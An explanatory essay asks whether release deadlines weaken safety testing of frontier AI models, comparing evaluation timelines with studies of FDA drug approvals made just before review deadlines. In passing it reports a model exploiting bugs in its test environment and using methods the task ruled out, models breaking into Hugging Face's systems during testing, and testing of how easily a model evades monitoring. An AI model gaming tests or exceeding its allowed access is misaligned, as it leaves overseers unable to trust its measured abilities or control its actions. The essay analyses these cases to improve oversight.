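# Do release deadlines weaken the safety testing of frontier AI models?

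## Release dates, safety tests and the three links to be proved

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A handful of companies build such models and release them in quick succession. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Before each release, the developer runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test the model's dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards. These tests take time, and a company that wants to launch before a rival has a reason to cut them short. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes the fear that models that can hack companies or help build biological weapons could reach the public before anyone knows what they can do.

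### What the tests measure, and who runs them

An ability test can take the form of an exam. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's published report on the model's tests and safeguards, gives the results of one with 322 questions about virology experiments. Each question describes a laboratory scenario and offers four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%.

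Other tests need people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, working alongside specialists in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against an engineered pathogen. Independent experts graded the plans. Reconvening a panel of biologists for a new version of the model takes longer than rerunning an exam, so the human tests are the most likely to be weakened when a schedule slips.

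A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests frontier models, gave three reasons for doing this. Somebody may modify the model later, for instance after stealing it. Users of a popular model will try many approaches, and testers can hardly set an upper limit on what clever prompting might achieve. An outside tester may also suspect that the developer has tuned the model to fail that particular test.

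Refusals can also make test results misleading. On 60 questions about the hands-on know-how behind biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%, well under the expert baseline of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success to get a cautious upper estimate, the score rose to 90%. Taken at face value, the lower score might have been a false negative, a test result that misses a danger the model poses.

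Even a careful test gives only a minimum estimate of what a model can do. OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more. Time matters mainly because a tester who stops early has probably missed some of what the model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that extra time also lets testers catch results that overstate a danger.

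Most of this work happens inside the company that built the model. Anthropic ran most of its Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house but also engaged external evaluators. Such evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding external testing, but that doubts remain about the state of the science and the testers' independence.

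External evaluators mostly need a developer's invitation to test its models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". METR (2026) disclosed in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, but added that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which cites the Financial Times.

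Developers can respond to the results in several ways. They set capability thresholds in advance, and a model that crosses one needs stronger protection. Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it after adding safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the model's files, monitoring of everything the model does with tools, and a behavioural test that could block its use by OpenAI's own staff. Another option is to release a model to fewer people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company began the GPT-5.6 launch with a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. A developer can also delay a release or withhold the model altogether.

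### From checkpoint to launch

Testing starts during training. The developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds, and its own staff test several of them. External evaluators get access to one or more checkpoints, usually through a connection to the developer's servers. The developer adds or strengthens safeguards and then retests. Before Astra's launch, for example, OpenAI tested whether the model resisted old jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Finally, the developer judges the risks and decides whether to release the model. Anthropic bases its final judgement on the version it plans to release and on the trend across earlier checkpoints. The developer publishes the system card with the model but can still change it afterwards. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after launch, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores because it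 had misconfigured the tests.

Real evaluations are less tidy than this. METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's November 2025 coding model. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. OpenAI answered METR's most pressing questions about the model on 10 November. On 11 November METR learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November, two days after the bug notice. METR describes the evaluation as lasting two weeks, but apart from some work on the early checkpoint, the results date from after the bug notice.

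If the company has already promised a launch date and training runs late, or a bug turns up as it did here, each lost day leaves less time for external tests, for retesting new safeguards, and for people to read and debate the results. Starting the tests on an earlier checkpoint recovers some of that time, but the model tested may then differ from the one released. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly during the last 20 working days before release.

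Evaluators also do less testing than the number of days suggests. Axios reported that external evaluators often share a single connection with a usage cap, and cannot run large evaluations in the time they have. AISI, which examined how easily Astra could evade monitoring, said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

Dates before the public launch now matter too. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come with internal deployment, when a developer uses a model for its own work. The deadline for testing is then the day staff get access, which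 outsiders seldom learn.

### Three links

The argument that release deadlines endanger the public joins three claims:

- Competition shortens or hurries testing.
- Hurried testing is worse testing.
- Worse testing leads to more harm after release.

Each link needs its own evidence. For the effect of competition, the evidence comes largely from testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI, racing Google, Meta and xAI, gave evaluators days, compared with six months for GPT-4. The testers saw the schedules, so their accounts carry some weight. But tests can be shortened for reasons other than rivalry, such as the expense of computing time. Chan regards short windows as "downstream" of the arrangement's voluntary basis, and if that is right, a company with no competitors might still give outsiders only three days. Anthropic's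 refusal left AISI with no testing time before release, but it is not evidence about competition until someone establishes the reason.

Charnock and colleagues describe how short deadlines weaken safety testing. With one to three weeks, evaluators can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack the time to design new methods, build the software that lets a model act on a task, or repeat tests that failed. This is a judgement based on published reports and expert discussions. To measure the effect directly, evaluators would need to test the same model under a short deadline and again with ample time, then compare what they found.

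Tests can also be poor for reasons that have little to do with deadlines. METR had unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw reasoning, but still failed to get a robust measurement of its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol kept exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Another two weeks of the same tests would have done little to show which estimate was right.

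The link between worse testing and more harm is the easiest of the three to take for granted. A danger that testing misses causes harm only if something triggers it and the safeguards fail. Sometimes the safeguards do not depend on the exact test result. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether its recent models cross its threshold for being able to help with known biological weapons, but it treats them as if they do and applies the matching protections. A less careful test of that one ability would therefore have changed little.

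A good test can also fail to prevent harm if nobody acts on it, so a longer test protects people only where its result can change what the company does. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, traced what companies did about findings in 449 evaluation reports. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. The count includes only responses that a company documented and attributed to the finding. Because it leaves out fixes that companies didn't report this way, the true rate of inaction may be a good deal lower.

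Any of the three claims can therefore hold while another fails. For example, competition might shorten tests that were longer than necessary, or haste might ruin a test whose result nobody was going to use. Invented figures can show how the links combine. Suppose that, among models with a serious hidden danger, competition shortens each evaluation by five working days, each lost day adds one percentage point to the chance of missing the danger, and one miss in ten leads to harm that a finding would have prevented. Competition then adds 5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.005, or one harmful release for every 200 such models. If any of the three figures were zero, competition would add no harmful releases.

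### Short tests and hurried tests

Whether a safety test is hurried depends on how far the time it needs exceeds the time available before the release date. This shortfall is the time pressure on the test, and a short test may have none. An evaluation that needs three days and has four is under no pressure, but one that needs forty days and has twenty-five is fifteen days short, even though it runs about six times as long.

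Small updates may need very little safety testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a common method, which is to compare a new model with one that has already been tested. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than a model the developer judged safe enough to release, its biological risk is probably no higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, and Anthropic may skip its most laborious studies for models of that kind. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a similar case. METR put its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and judged it a low-risk incremental step, relying in part on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified. The rush that November, including the late bug, may therefore have done very little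 harm.

But someone has to estimate how much testing time a model needs before the tests have shown what it can do. A developer in a hurry has a strong incentive to call its next model a small update, and an unexpected result on the third day can extend testing from one week to six.

Long tests can also be rushed at the end. A company might study early checkpoints for three months, receive the final one on a Thursday and launch the following Monday. The published numbers need careful reading because access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of evaluation, as miclchen cautions in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

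Few public records exist for checking whether release deadlines weaken the safety testing of frontier AI models. Drug approval has better records, because the regulator dates its decisions, has a deadline for each, and records later warnings and withdrawals. Researchers used these records and found that drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems later, but the US Food and Drug Administration disputed the finding.

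## Drugs approved just before a deadline: the studies and the dispute

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Drug companies and patients' groups complained that it was too slow. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), under which companies pay fees that the FDA spends on more reviewers, and in return the reviewers work to a deadline.

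### The law and its clocks

The FDA's deadline for reviewing a drug is counted from the day the company submits its application. The 1992 law allowed 12 months for a standard drug and six for a priority drug, meaning one that treats a condition with no satisfactory therapy or that improves significantly on existing treatments. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) reports that the FDA was to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications of each kind by 1997. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, led this study and most of the research that followed. When Congress renewed the law in 1997, it shortened the standard deadline to ten months, which the FDA was to meet for 30% of standard applications in 1999 and 90% by 2002. The 2002 renewal kept the same deadlines, and another renewal lengthened them in 2012.

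The fee programme lapsed every five years unless Congress renewed it, and Congress linked renewal to the FDA's record of meeting its targets. The agency faced no direct penalty for missing the date for a single drug, but a bad record put the reviewers' own salaries at risk. In 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

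A decision counted towards the 90% target only if the agency made it within 12 months. The agency therefore had a reason to hurry when a drug was in its eleventh month, but gained little by hurrying once the drug was in its thirteenth.

The FDA can meet a deadline by sending an application back with a list of problems, which the company can then answer to begin a second review cycle. Deadlines therefore do harm only if some reviewers who run out of time approve a doubtful drug instead of sending the application back. Janet Woodcock, who directed drug evaluation at the FDA, denied that this happened. She called the deadlines "guidelines" and told reporters that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready.

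### Approvals bunch up before the deadline

The FDA's review deadlines changed the timing of approvals. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), studied 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated the hazard of approval, which is the chance that a drug still waiting at the start of the month is approved during it.

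Before the 1992 law, priority drugs were less likely to be approved in the sixth month than in any other month of the first year. After the six-month deadline took effect, the approval rate among priority drugs still under review was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and about twelve times as high as in month eight. Standard drugs followed a similar pattern, with approvals peaking in month 12 under their 12-month deadline. After Congress shortened that deadline to ten months, the approval rate in month ten among standard drugs still under review rose to about nineteen times its earlier level. The drop after month ten was less clear and could be due to chance.

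The peak moved when Congress moved the deadline, which is good evidence that the deadline caused it. If standard reviews took about a year to do properly, approvals would have kept peaking in month 12. An earlier study by Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn estimated that the chance of approval rose 3.4 times before a deadline. The FDA did not dispute that approvals bunched near deadlines. Its deputy director for drugs, Douglas Throckmorton, said that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the target date, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

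Approvals can bunch before a deadline even when reviewers work carefully. Reviewers who properly finish a job in nine months may still wait until the tenth to sign it off because nothing rewards them for finishing early. Researchers therefore had to look at what happened to the drugs afterwards to find out whether approvals just before the deadline were worse.

### The 2008 study

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008, examined 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. It compared the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before the target date with the other 216, counting those that later left the market for safety reasons or received a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. KFF Health News reported that 14% of the near-deadline drugs had one of these problems, compared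 with 3% of the others. Of the 21 affected drugs, 14 were near-deadline approvals.

Researchers usually report such a comparison as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of cases where it happened divided by the number where it didn't. Of the 97 near-deadline drugs, 14 had a serious problem and 83 did not, so the odds were 14/83, or 0.169. For the other drugs, the odds were 7/209, or 0.033. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5.0. A ratio of 1 would mean that the odds were the same for both groups.

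An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Here the probability of a problem was 14.4% for near-deadline drugs and 3.2% for the comparison group, so near-deadline drugs were about 4.5 times as likely to have one. The two ratios are close when the event is rare. With rates of 60% and 30%, the odds ratio would be 3.5, but the ratio of probabilities would be only 2. Researchers still use odds ratios because logistic regression, the standard method for adjusting a yes-or-no outcome for other factors, produces them.

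Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported a separate odds ratio for each kind of problem. It was 5.5 for a safety withdrawal (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), 4.4 for a new boxed warning (1.2 to 20.5), and 3.3 for the manufacturer stopping sales of at least one form of the drug, such as a particular tablet (1.5 to 7.5). These intervals are very wide. The one for withdrawals is consistent with odds 30% higher or more than 25 times as high.

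In the data from Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, the length of a drug's review did not predict later problems. This matters because a short review and a hurried one can look alike. In their technical companion paper, they also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved very early and drugs approved after the deadline, and found that near-deadline drugs fared differently from both. If speed alone were dangerous, the very early approvals should have turned out worst. If the problems came from difficult drugs that take a long time to review, the late approvals should have turned out worst. Neither explanation fits well with problems concentrated just before the deadline.

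Carpenter told reporters that nobody could point to a single drug and say that two more months of FDA review would have made the difference.

### The FDA checks the list

The FDA immediately said it could not reproduce the study's numbers. Throckmorton called the gap between the agency's data and the study's "considerable", and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli set out the objections in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and his coauthors published a correction in July 2008. Carpenter conceded that "we omitted four or five of the black box warnings", but said that the FDA had missed many of its own, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The correction reduced the number of near-deadline drugs from 97 to 88. Their rate of serious problems was 15%, compared with 5% for the other 226 drugs.

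The FDA published its own list of drugs, with withdrawals and boxed warnings up to the end of 2007. The list also had 88 near-deadline drugs and 226 others, but the FDA tested withdrawals and warnings separately. Five of the 88 had left the market (5.7%), compared with six of the 226 (2.7%), a difference with a p-value of 0.19. Ten of the 88 had a new boxed warning (11.4%), compared with 19 of the 226 (8.4%), with a p-value of 0.395. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if timing made no difference. Both values are above 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

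Some drugs appear under both headings. Counting each entry once makes the FDA's list comparable with the study's combined figures:

| Count | Near-deadline drugs with a serious problem | Other drugs with a serious problem | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, March 2008 | 14 of 97 (14%) | 7 of 216 (3%) | 5.0 |
| Corrected study, July 2008 | about 13 of 88 (15%) | about 11 of 226 (5%) | about 3.4 |
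| FDA list | 13 of 88 (15%) | 23 of 226 (10%) | 1.5 |

The two sides came to agree about the near-deadline drugs, at least on the number of problems. They still disagreed about the comparison group, in which the FDA found roughly twice as many problems as Carpenter's team did. By the FDA's count, the near-deadline drugs still did somewhat worse, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

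The five near-deadline drugs withdrawn from the market were Vioxx, Bextra, Baycol, Rezulin and Raxar. If near-deadline drugs had left the market at the same rate as the others, there would have been between two and three withdrawals, so the whole difference in the FDA's figures is fewer than three drugs. The antibiotic Trovan also appears twice among the ten near-deadline warnings, with the same approval and warning dates, because the FDA listed its two active ingredients separately.

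There were too few events for the FDA's p-values to show that deadlines were harmless. The agency's withdrawal figures give an odds ratio of 2.2, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 7.4. That range includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and the 5.5 that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first reported.

The result depends just as much on what counts as a safety problem. Eight of the 19 warnings in the FDA's comparison group went to psychiatric drugs between January 2005 and September 2006. The antidepressants Celexa and Cymbalta received theirs on the same day, as did the antipsychotics Zyprexa and Abilify. Among the near-deadline drugs, the diabetes treatments Avandia and Actos also received their warnings on the same day. Warnings like these usually follow new evidence about a whole class of medicines, so they are weak evidence of how carefully the FDA reviewed any one application. Leaving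 out the eight psychiatric drugs and the two diabetes drugs would change the rates from 15% for near-deadline drugs and 10% for the comparison group to 12.5% and 6.6%. That count is not necessarily the right one, but it shows how much a reasonable choice of definition can change the result.

### Drugs that went back for a second review

More seriously, the comparison group may include drugs whose deadlines the FDA met. Carpenter's team measured time from the first submission, so a standard drug approved in month 14 counted as having missed its deadline, even if the FDA had met it by sending the application back in month 10 and then approved the drug after the company responded. The FDA's own table also puts these drugs in the comparison group, because it defines a near-deadline approval as one in the first review cycle.

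In the FDA's list of troubled drugs, 19 of the 23 in the comparison group, which supposedly had no deadline pressure, followed this route and went through two or three cycles. The other four won approval in the first cycle. The FDA approved one of them, Orlaam, 18 days after receiving the application, and the drug later left the market.

A resubmitted application also has its own target date. Approvals near the first-cycle deadline make up only 28% of the total, so if Throckmorton was right that the vast majority of approvals come at or just before the target date, many drugs in the comparison group must have been approved close to a later deadline. The analysis treats these drugs as unhurried, but some may have had a hurried final review. Including them in the comparison group would make a real effect of haste look smaller than it was.

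The returned drugs could distort the comparison in either direction. Reviewers had found something wrong with them the first time, so they may have been riskier than average, which would raise the comparison group's rate and hide a deadline effect. But they also received extra scrutiny, which may have removed dangers or added label warnings before they went on sale. That would lower the rate and exaggerate the effect.

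Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of the 226 comparison drugs won approval in the first cycle and had four problems, while the other 146 needed more cycles and had 19. The same list would then support two fair readings. The first-cycle drugs would have a problem rate of 5%, well below the 15% for near-deadline drugs, so deadlines would appear to do a great deal of harm. The other drugs would have a rate of 13%, almost as high as the near-deadline rate, so sending a drug back would appear to achieve little.

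The right comparison depends on what the FDA would otherwise have done. A reviewer with doubts in month ten could have sent the drug back instead of hurrying the approval, but the drugs that were sent back are only weak evidence of what would have happened, because the FDA chose which ones to return. Studies of frontier models will have the same problem when a developer finds a fault, postpones its launch and tests again, because the delayed model may have been tested more thoroughly than those released on time.

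### The 2012 study

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied the question again in 2012, using 337 drugs that the FDA had approved between 1993 and 2007. For near-deadline approvals, they found an odds ratio of 3.27 for a new boxed warning and 6.92 for a safety withdrawal. The researchers describe these ratios as multiples of the probability, but they are multiples of the odds. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the reported standard errors, are roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Near-deadline drugs also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts, which are letters, press releases and advisories about a drug's risks.

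The odds ratio for discontinued forms, which was 3.3 and statistically significant in 2008, fell to 1.54 and was no longer significant. Carpenter and his co-authors found some sign of a link among standard drugs and none among priority drugs, but acknowledged that they had no prior reason to expect that difference. Discontinuation is also the weakest of the four outcomes as a measure of safety, since companies often drop a form of a drug because too few people buy it.

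Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline might have been more dangerous to begin with. The 2012 analysis adjusted for the disease each drug treats, its priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's earlier approvals and the year of submission. Priority status made no clear difference. Drugs for diseases that already had many treatments were more likely to receive a boxed warning, the opposite of what one would expect if the safety problems arose because reviewers were unfamiliar with the kind of drug.

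The team also tried matching, which compares each near-deadline drug with others that have similar recorded characteristics. The results varied somewhat across all these checks, but none showed near-deadline drugs doing significantly better. This makes the choice of statistical model less of a concern. However, the authors say that their method cannot rule out a difference that nobody recorded, such as a worrying signal in a drug's clinical trials.

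The small number of withdrawals also limits how much adjustment the model can support. The model for withdrawals included terms for 137 diseases, an average of fewer than three drugs per disease. The FDA's list had only 11 withdrawals in total up to 2007. An estimate based on about that many cases can change substantially when one case moves from one group to the other.

### How a deadline might do damage

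None of these counts shows what reviewers did differently in the final weeks. Carpenter and colleagues' 2012 study offers a possible mechanism but does not test it. Late in a review, the FDA consults its outside advisers and settles the label that tells doctors about a drug's risks and who should not take it, so this work would suffer if time ran short. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about having too little time to review and debate applications, and both staff and inspectors thought the deadlines encouraged a rush to finish labels.

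The team also had data on whether drugs approved between 1986 and 2006 went before a committee of outside advisers. Drugs under the deadline system were significantly less likely to do so than drugs from before it. Within the deadline system, drugs approved just before a deadline seemed less likely to go before a committee than the rest, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. The authors call the evidence preliminary. There could also be a harmless explanation, because the FDA takes its difficult cases to a committee, which takes time, and the drugs that skipped one may have been easier cases that could finish in the first review cycle.

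Under this explanation, "worse testing" would mean a rushed review of the trial results. The clinical trials were over before the review clock started, so a deadline could shorten only the reading of the results, the argument about them and the writing of the warnings. For frontier models, the tests often run up against the release date, as METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed, and the debate over the results comes after that. If the mechanism is real, a deadline could weaken AI evaluations more than it weakened drug reviews.

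### The comment and the 2017 study

Three economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed the 2012 findings in a comment titled *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the data contained several clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious confounders (factors that affect both the timing of an approval and the later harm). When they used a cleaned data set and added plausible confounders, the link between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had written to the journal in 2008.

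The same three economists and two colleagues later used an internal FDA database to follow 219 drugs until July 2016 (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors*). By then, 11 had left the market over safety and 30 had received new boxed warnings. The odds of a new warning were 3.88 times as high for drugs that already had a boxed warning when they were approved, and 3.51 times as high for priority drugs. The size of the clinical trials made no difference. Neither did the review time window, which, according to Mezher (2017), *FDA Officials*, measured how close to its target date the FDA had approved the drug.

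The 2012 study adjusted for priority status but not for whether a drug had a boxed warning at approval. A drug approved with a boxed warning has known dangers, and agreeing on the wording may take reviewers right up to the deadline. If so, the drug's risks, rather than haste, would explain both the late approval and the later safety problems. But a rushed review might also leave off a warning that the drug should have had from the start, and the FDA would then have to add it later. In that case, the missing warning would be part of the harm done by haste, and adjusting for it would hide some of the effect.

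Schick, Miller and colleagues went further and suggested that these later problems cannot be seen during a review and so might not be avoidable with current data. Their evidence shows only that a few easily counted features of an application, such as the number of patients in the trials, do not predict the problems. A reviewer with another month would spend it reading what had happened to those patients.

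The 2017 analysis also starts late, including only drugs submitted from 21 November 1997 onwards, when the FDA had already worked with review clocks for five years. Of the 13 near-deadline entries with a serious problem on the FDA's earlier list, eight were submitted before that date, including three of the five withdrawals. The analysis therefore mostly tests whether the pattern continued, and it found no sign that it had.

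The researchers on the FDA's side had better records, but also an interest in clearing their agency. Carpenter had no such tie, but he had to correct errors in his first data set. The journal articles listed in his *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to 2017, include that correction but no reply to the comment.

The pattern could have faded as new cases came in because the original finding was luck, or because reviewers had adapted to their deadlines. Carpenter and his co-authors had raised the second possibility in 2012, when they asked whether agencies learn over time to be both punctual and careful. By early 2008 the FDA had also told its managers that they could miss a deadline if they needed to, which would have weakened the pressure on the last drugs in the sample.

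## Telling short reviews, workload and competition apart

In 2017, Schick, Miller and colleagues reported that approval close to a target date made no difference, but Downing, Shah and colleagues found that it did. The second team followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Healio (2017) reported that, over a median of 11.7 years, the medicines had three safety withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. These 123 events involved 71 of the medicines, according to a BMJ blog, and 52 of the 222 had been approved within 60 days of their deadline.

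### Quick reviews and last-minute reviews

Near-deadline drugs had safety events at 1.90 times the rate of other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had 0.46 times the rate of drugs with longer reviews, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics*. These rate ratios compare the number of events over time, so a drug with three warnings counts three times, whereas the odds ratios in the earlier studies compared only how many drugs had any problem.

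That may partly explain why the two 2017 studies disagree. Schick's team counted new boxed warnings and withdrawals, while nearly half of the events in Downing's count were safety communications, which are milder.

Quick reviews had the best record, but haste may still do harm, because a quick review usually means an easy case. Suppose an easy application needs five months of work, while one with a puzzling signal in the liver tests needs fourteen. Under a ten-month deadline, reviewers approve the easy drug in month five. Unless they send the hard one back, they approve it in month ten, with four months of work left undone. A researcher who recorded only the length of each review would find more harm after long reviews and might conclude that the FDA should work faster.

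The two groups overlap, though. A priority drug approved on day 180, just before its six-month deadline, counts as both quick and near-deadline. If the two ratios multiply, its expected rate is 1.90 × 0.46 = 0.87 times that of a drug with neither feature. On these figures, the extra risk is mainly in drugs whose long reviews ended at the deadline.

Those reviews are also the most likely to involve difficult drugs, and Downing's figures cannot separate a drug's own risks from the effect of cutting its review short. The researchers called for more work on how rapid and near-deadline approvals relate to safety, as Fricker reported for ecancer.

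Reviewers could not have prevented all of these events. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common FDA approved drugs*. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has less than a 10% chance of including a single case. Side effects this rare should turn up after hurried and unhurried approvals alike, which would make any real effect of haste look smaller.

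### Deadlines set by the calendar

One way to tell a hurried review from a difficult one is to look at deadlines unrelated to the drug. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) uses year-ends, month-ends and holidays, with approvals from the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea going back to 1980. December had 18.6% of the approvals, compared with 8.3% if they were spread evenly across months. Approvals also surged in the last ten days of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

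Cohen and colleagues think this pattern arises because reviewers finish pending work before a natural break. Formal targets do not explain it, because they depend on each drug's application date and differ between countries. The FDA reports its yearly output for a fiscal year that ends in September, so a push to improve those figures would show up then.

They then counted the reports of harmful effects that doctors, patients and manufacturers submitted about each drug. The table compares drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, and converts the authors' logarithmic results to percentages. "Weak" marks results that are statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

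| Time of approval | Reports in the US | Reports in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| December | 23% more (weak) | 18% more |
| Last ten days of a month | 24% more | 8% more (weak) |
| Week before Thanksgiving | 144% more | 27% fewer (weak) |

The December effect is about 20% in both places, but the American figure is of borderline significance, with a 95% interval from no difference to about 51% more reports. In a separate US analysis that adjusted for how widely doctors prescribed each drug, the December excess was about 41% and clearly significant. This adjustment matters because a safe drug that millions take can collect more reports than a dangerous one that few take. A drug for several diseases also appears in the data several times, and the margins of error do not account for these repeats, so the true margins are probably wider.

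Thanksgiving provides a useful comparison because Europeans do not celebrate it. Drugs approved in Europe that week did not look worse, as they should have if companies everywhere simply brought out riskier drugs in late November. However, the American excess is suspiciously large, and so few drugs are approved in one week a year that a handful of heavily reported ones could produce it. Lunar New Year gives another reason for caution. The FDA has no reason to rush before it, and drugs approved that week did not have noticeably more reports in total. But they did have about 67% more reported deaths in the United States, a statistically significant difference where there should have been none. The December and month-end comparisons deserve more trust because they include many more drugs.

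Reviews should be more rushed when more work is left over. Cohen and colleagues measured the December workload by the share of a year's approvals that fell in that month. When the share was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reports in the United States, and the European result was similar. But this share counts the drugs the agency approved, not those awaiting review. If reviewers were more lenient in some Decembers for any other reason, both the share and the number of reports would rise. Cohen and colleagues had no dates for rejected drugs, so they could not tell a heavy workload from pressure to raise a low yearly total.

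Companies might also have caused the pattern by timing their weakest applications to fall due in the December rush. To test this, the authors worked out each US application's formal deadline. Drugs due in December had slightly fewer reports than others, and companies did not submit unusually many applications at the times that would make them due in December. Both findings count against a large effect of company timing. But the interval around the first estimate allows up to about 31% more reports for drugs due in December, so an effect as big as the one the authors were trying to explain is still possible.

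Drugs approved in December were also no more likely than others to have a new kind of molecule or a new biological target. This is some evidence that agencies don't save their hardest cases for the end of the year, though a drug that isn't novel can still be hard to judge.

Cohen and colleagues used the 20% excess to estimate the number of additional deaths. With 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the European Union, about 1,200 reports per drug, and deaths in 7.6% of reports, the excess comes to 77 × 1,200 × 0.20 × 0.076, or about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raised the figure to 9,000. These estimates attribute the whole difference to rushed review and leave out the patients whom the drugs helped. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that looser review could benefit patients overall if agencies are normally too cautious, but add that even then it would make little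 sense to loosen it only before a holiday.

### A reward for being on time

A deadline can produce bad decisions even if nobody rushes. Carpenter and Grimmer (2009) showed this in *The Downside of Deadlines* with a mathematical model of a regulator who learns about a drug over time and earns a bonus for approving it before a deadline.

The regulator starts with a guess based on earlier drugs, whose quality averages m with variance s. Evidence about the new drug then builds up gradually, with random noise of variance σ² per unit of time. After time t, if the accumulated evidence is x, the best estimate of the drug's quality is

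(m/s + x/σ²) ÷ (1/s + t/σ²).

The estimate is a weighted average of the first guess and the evidence, with more weight on the evidence as time passes. The remaining uncertainty is 1 ÷ (1/s + t/σ²). If s is 1 and σ² is 4, for example, four months of evidence cut the uncertainty from 1 to 0.5, and halving it again takes another eight months. Dangerous side effects appear in the model as sudden drops in the drug's value.

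At any moment the regulator can approve the drug or wait. Waiting brings more evidence but delays the benefit of approval, so the best policy is to approve as soon as the estimate reaches a threshold. The threshold falls slowly over time because the regulator learns less from each further month.

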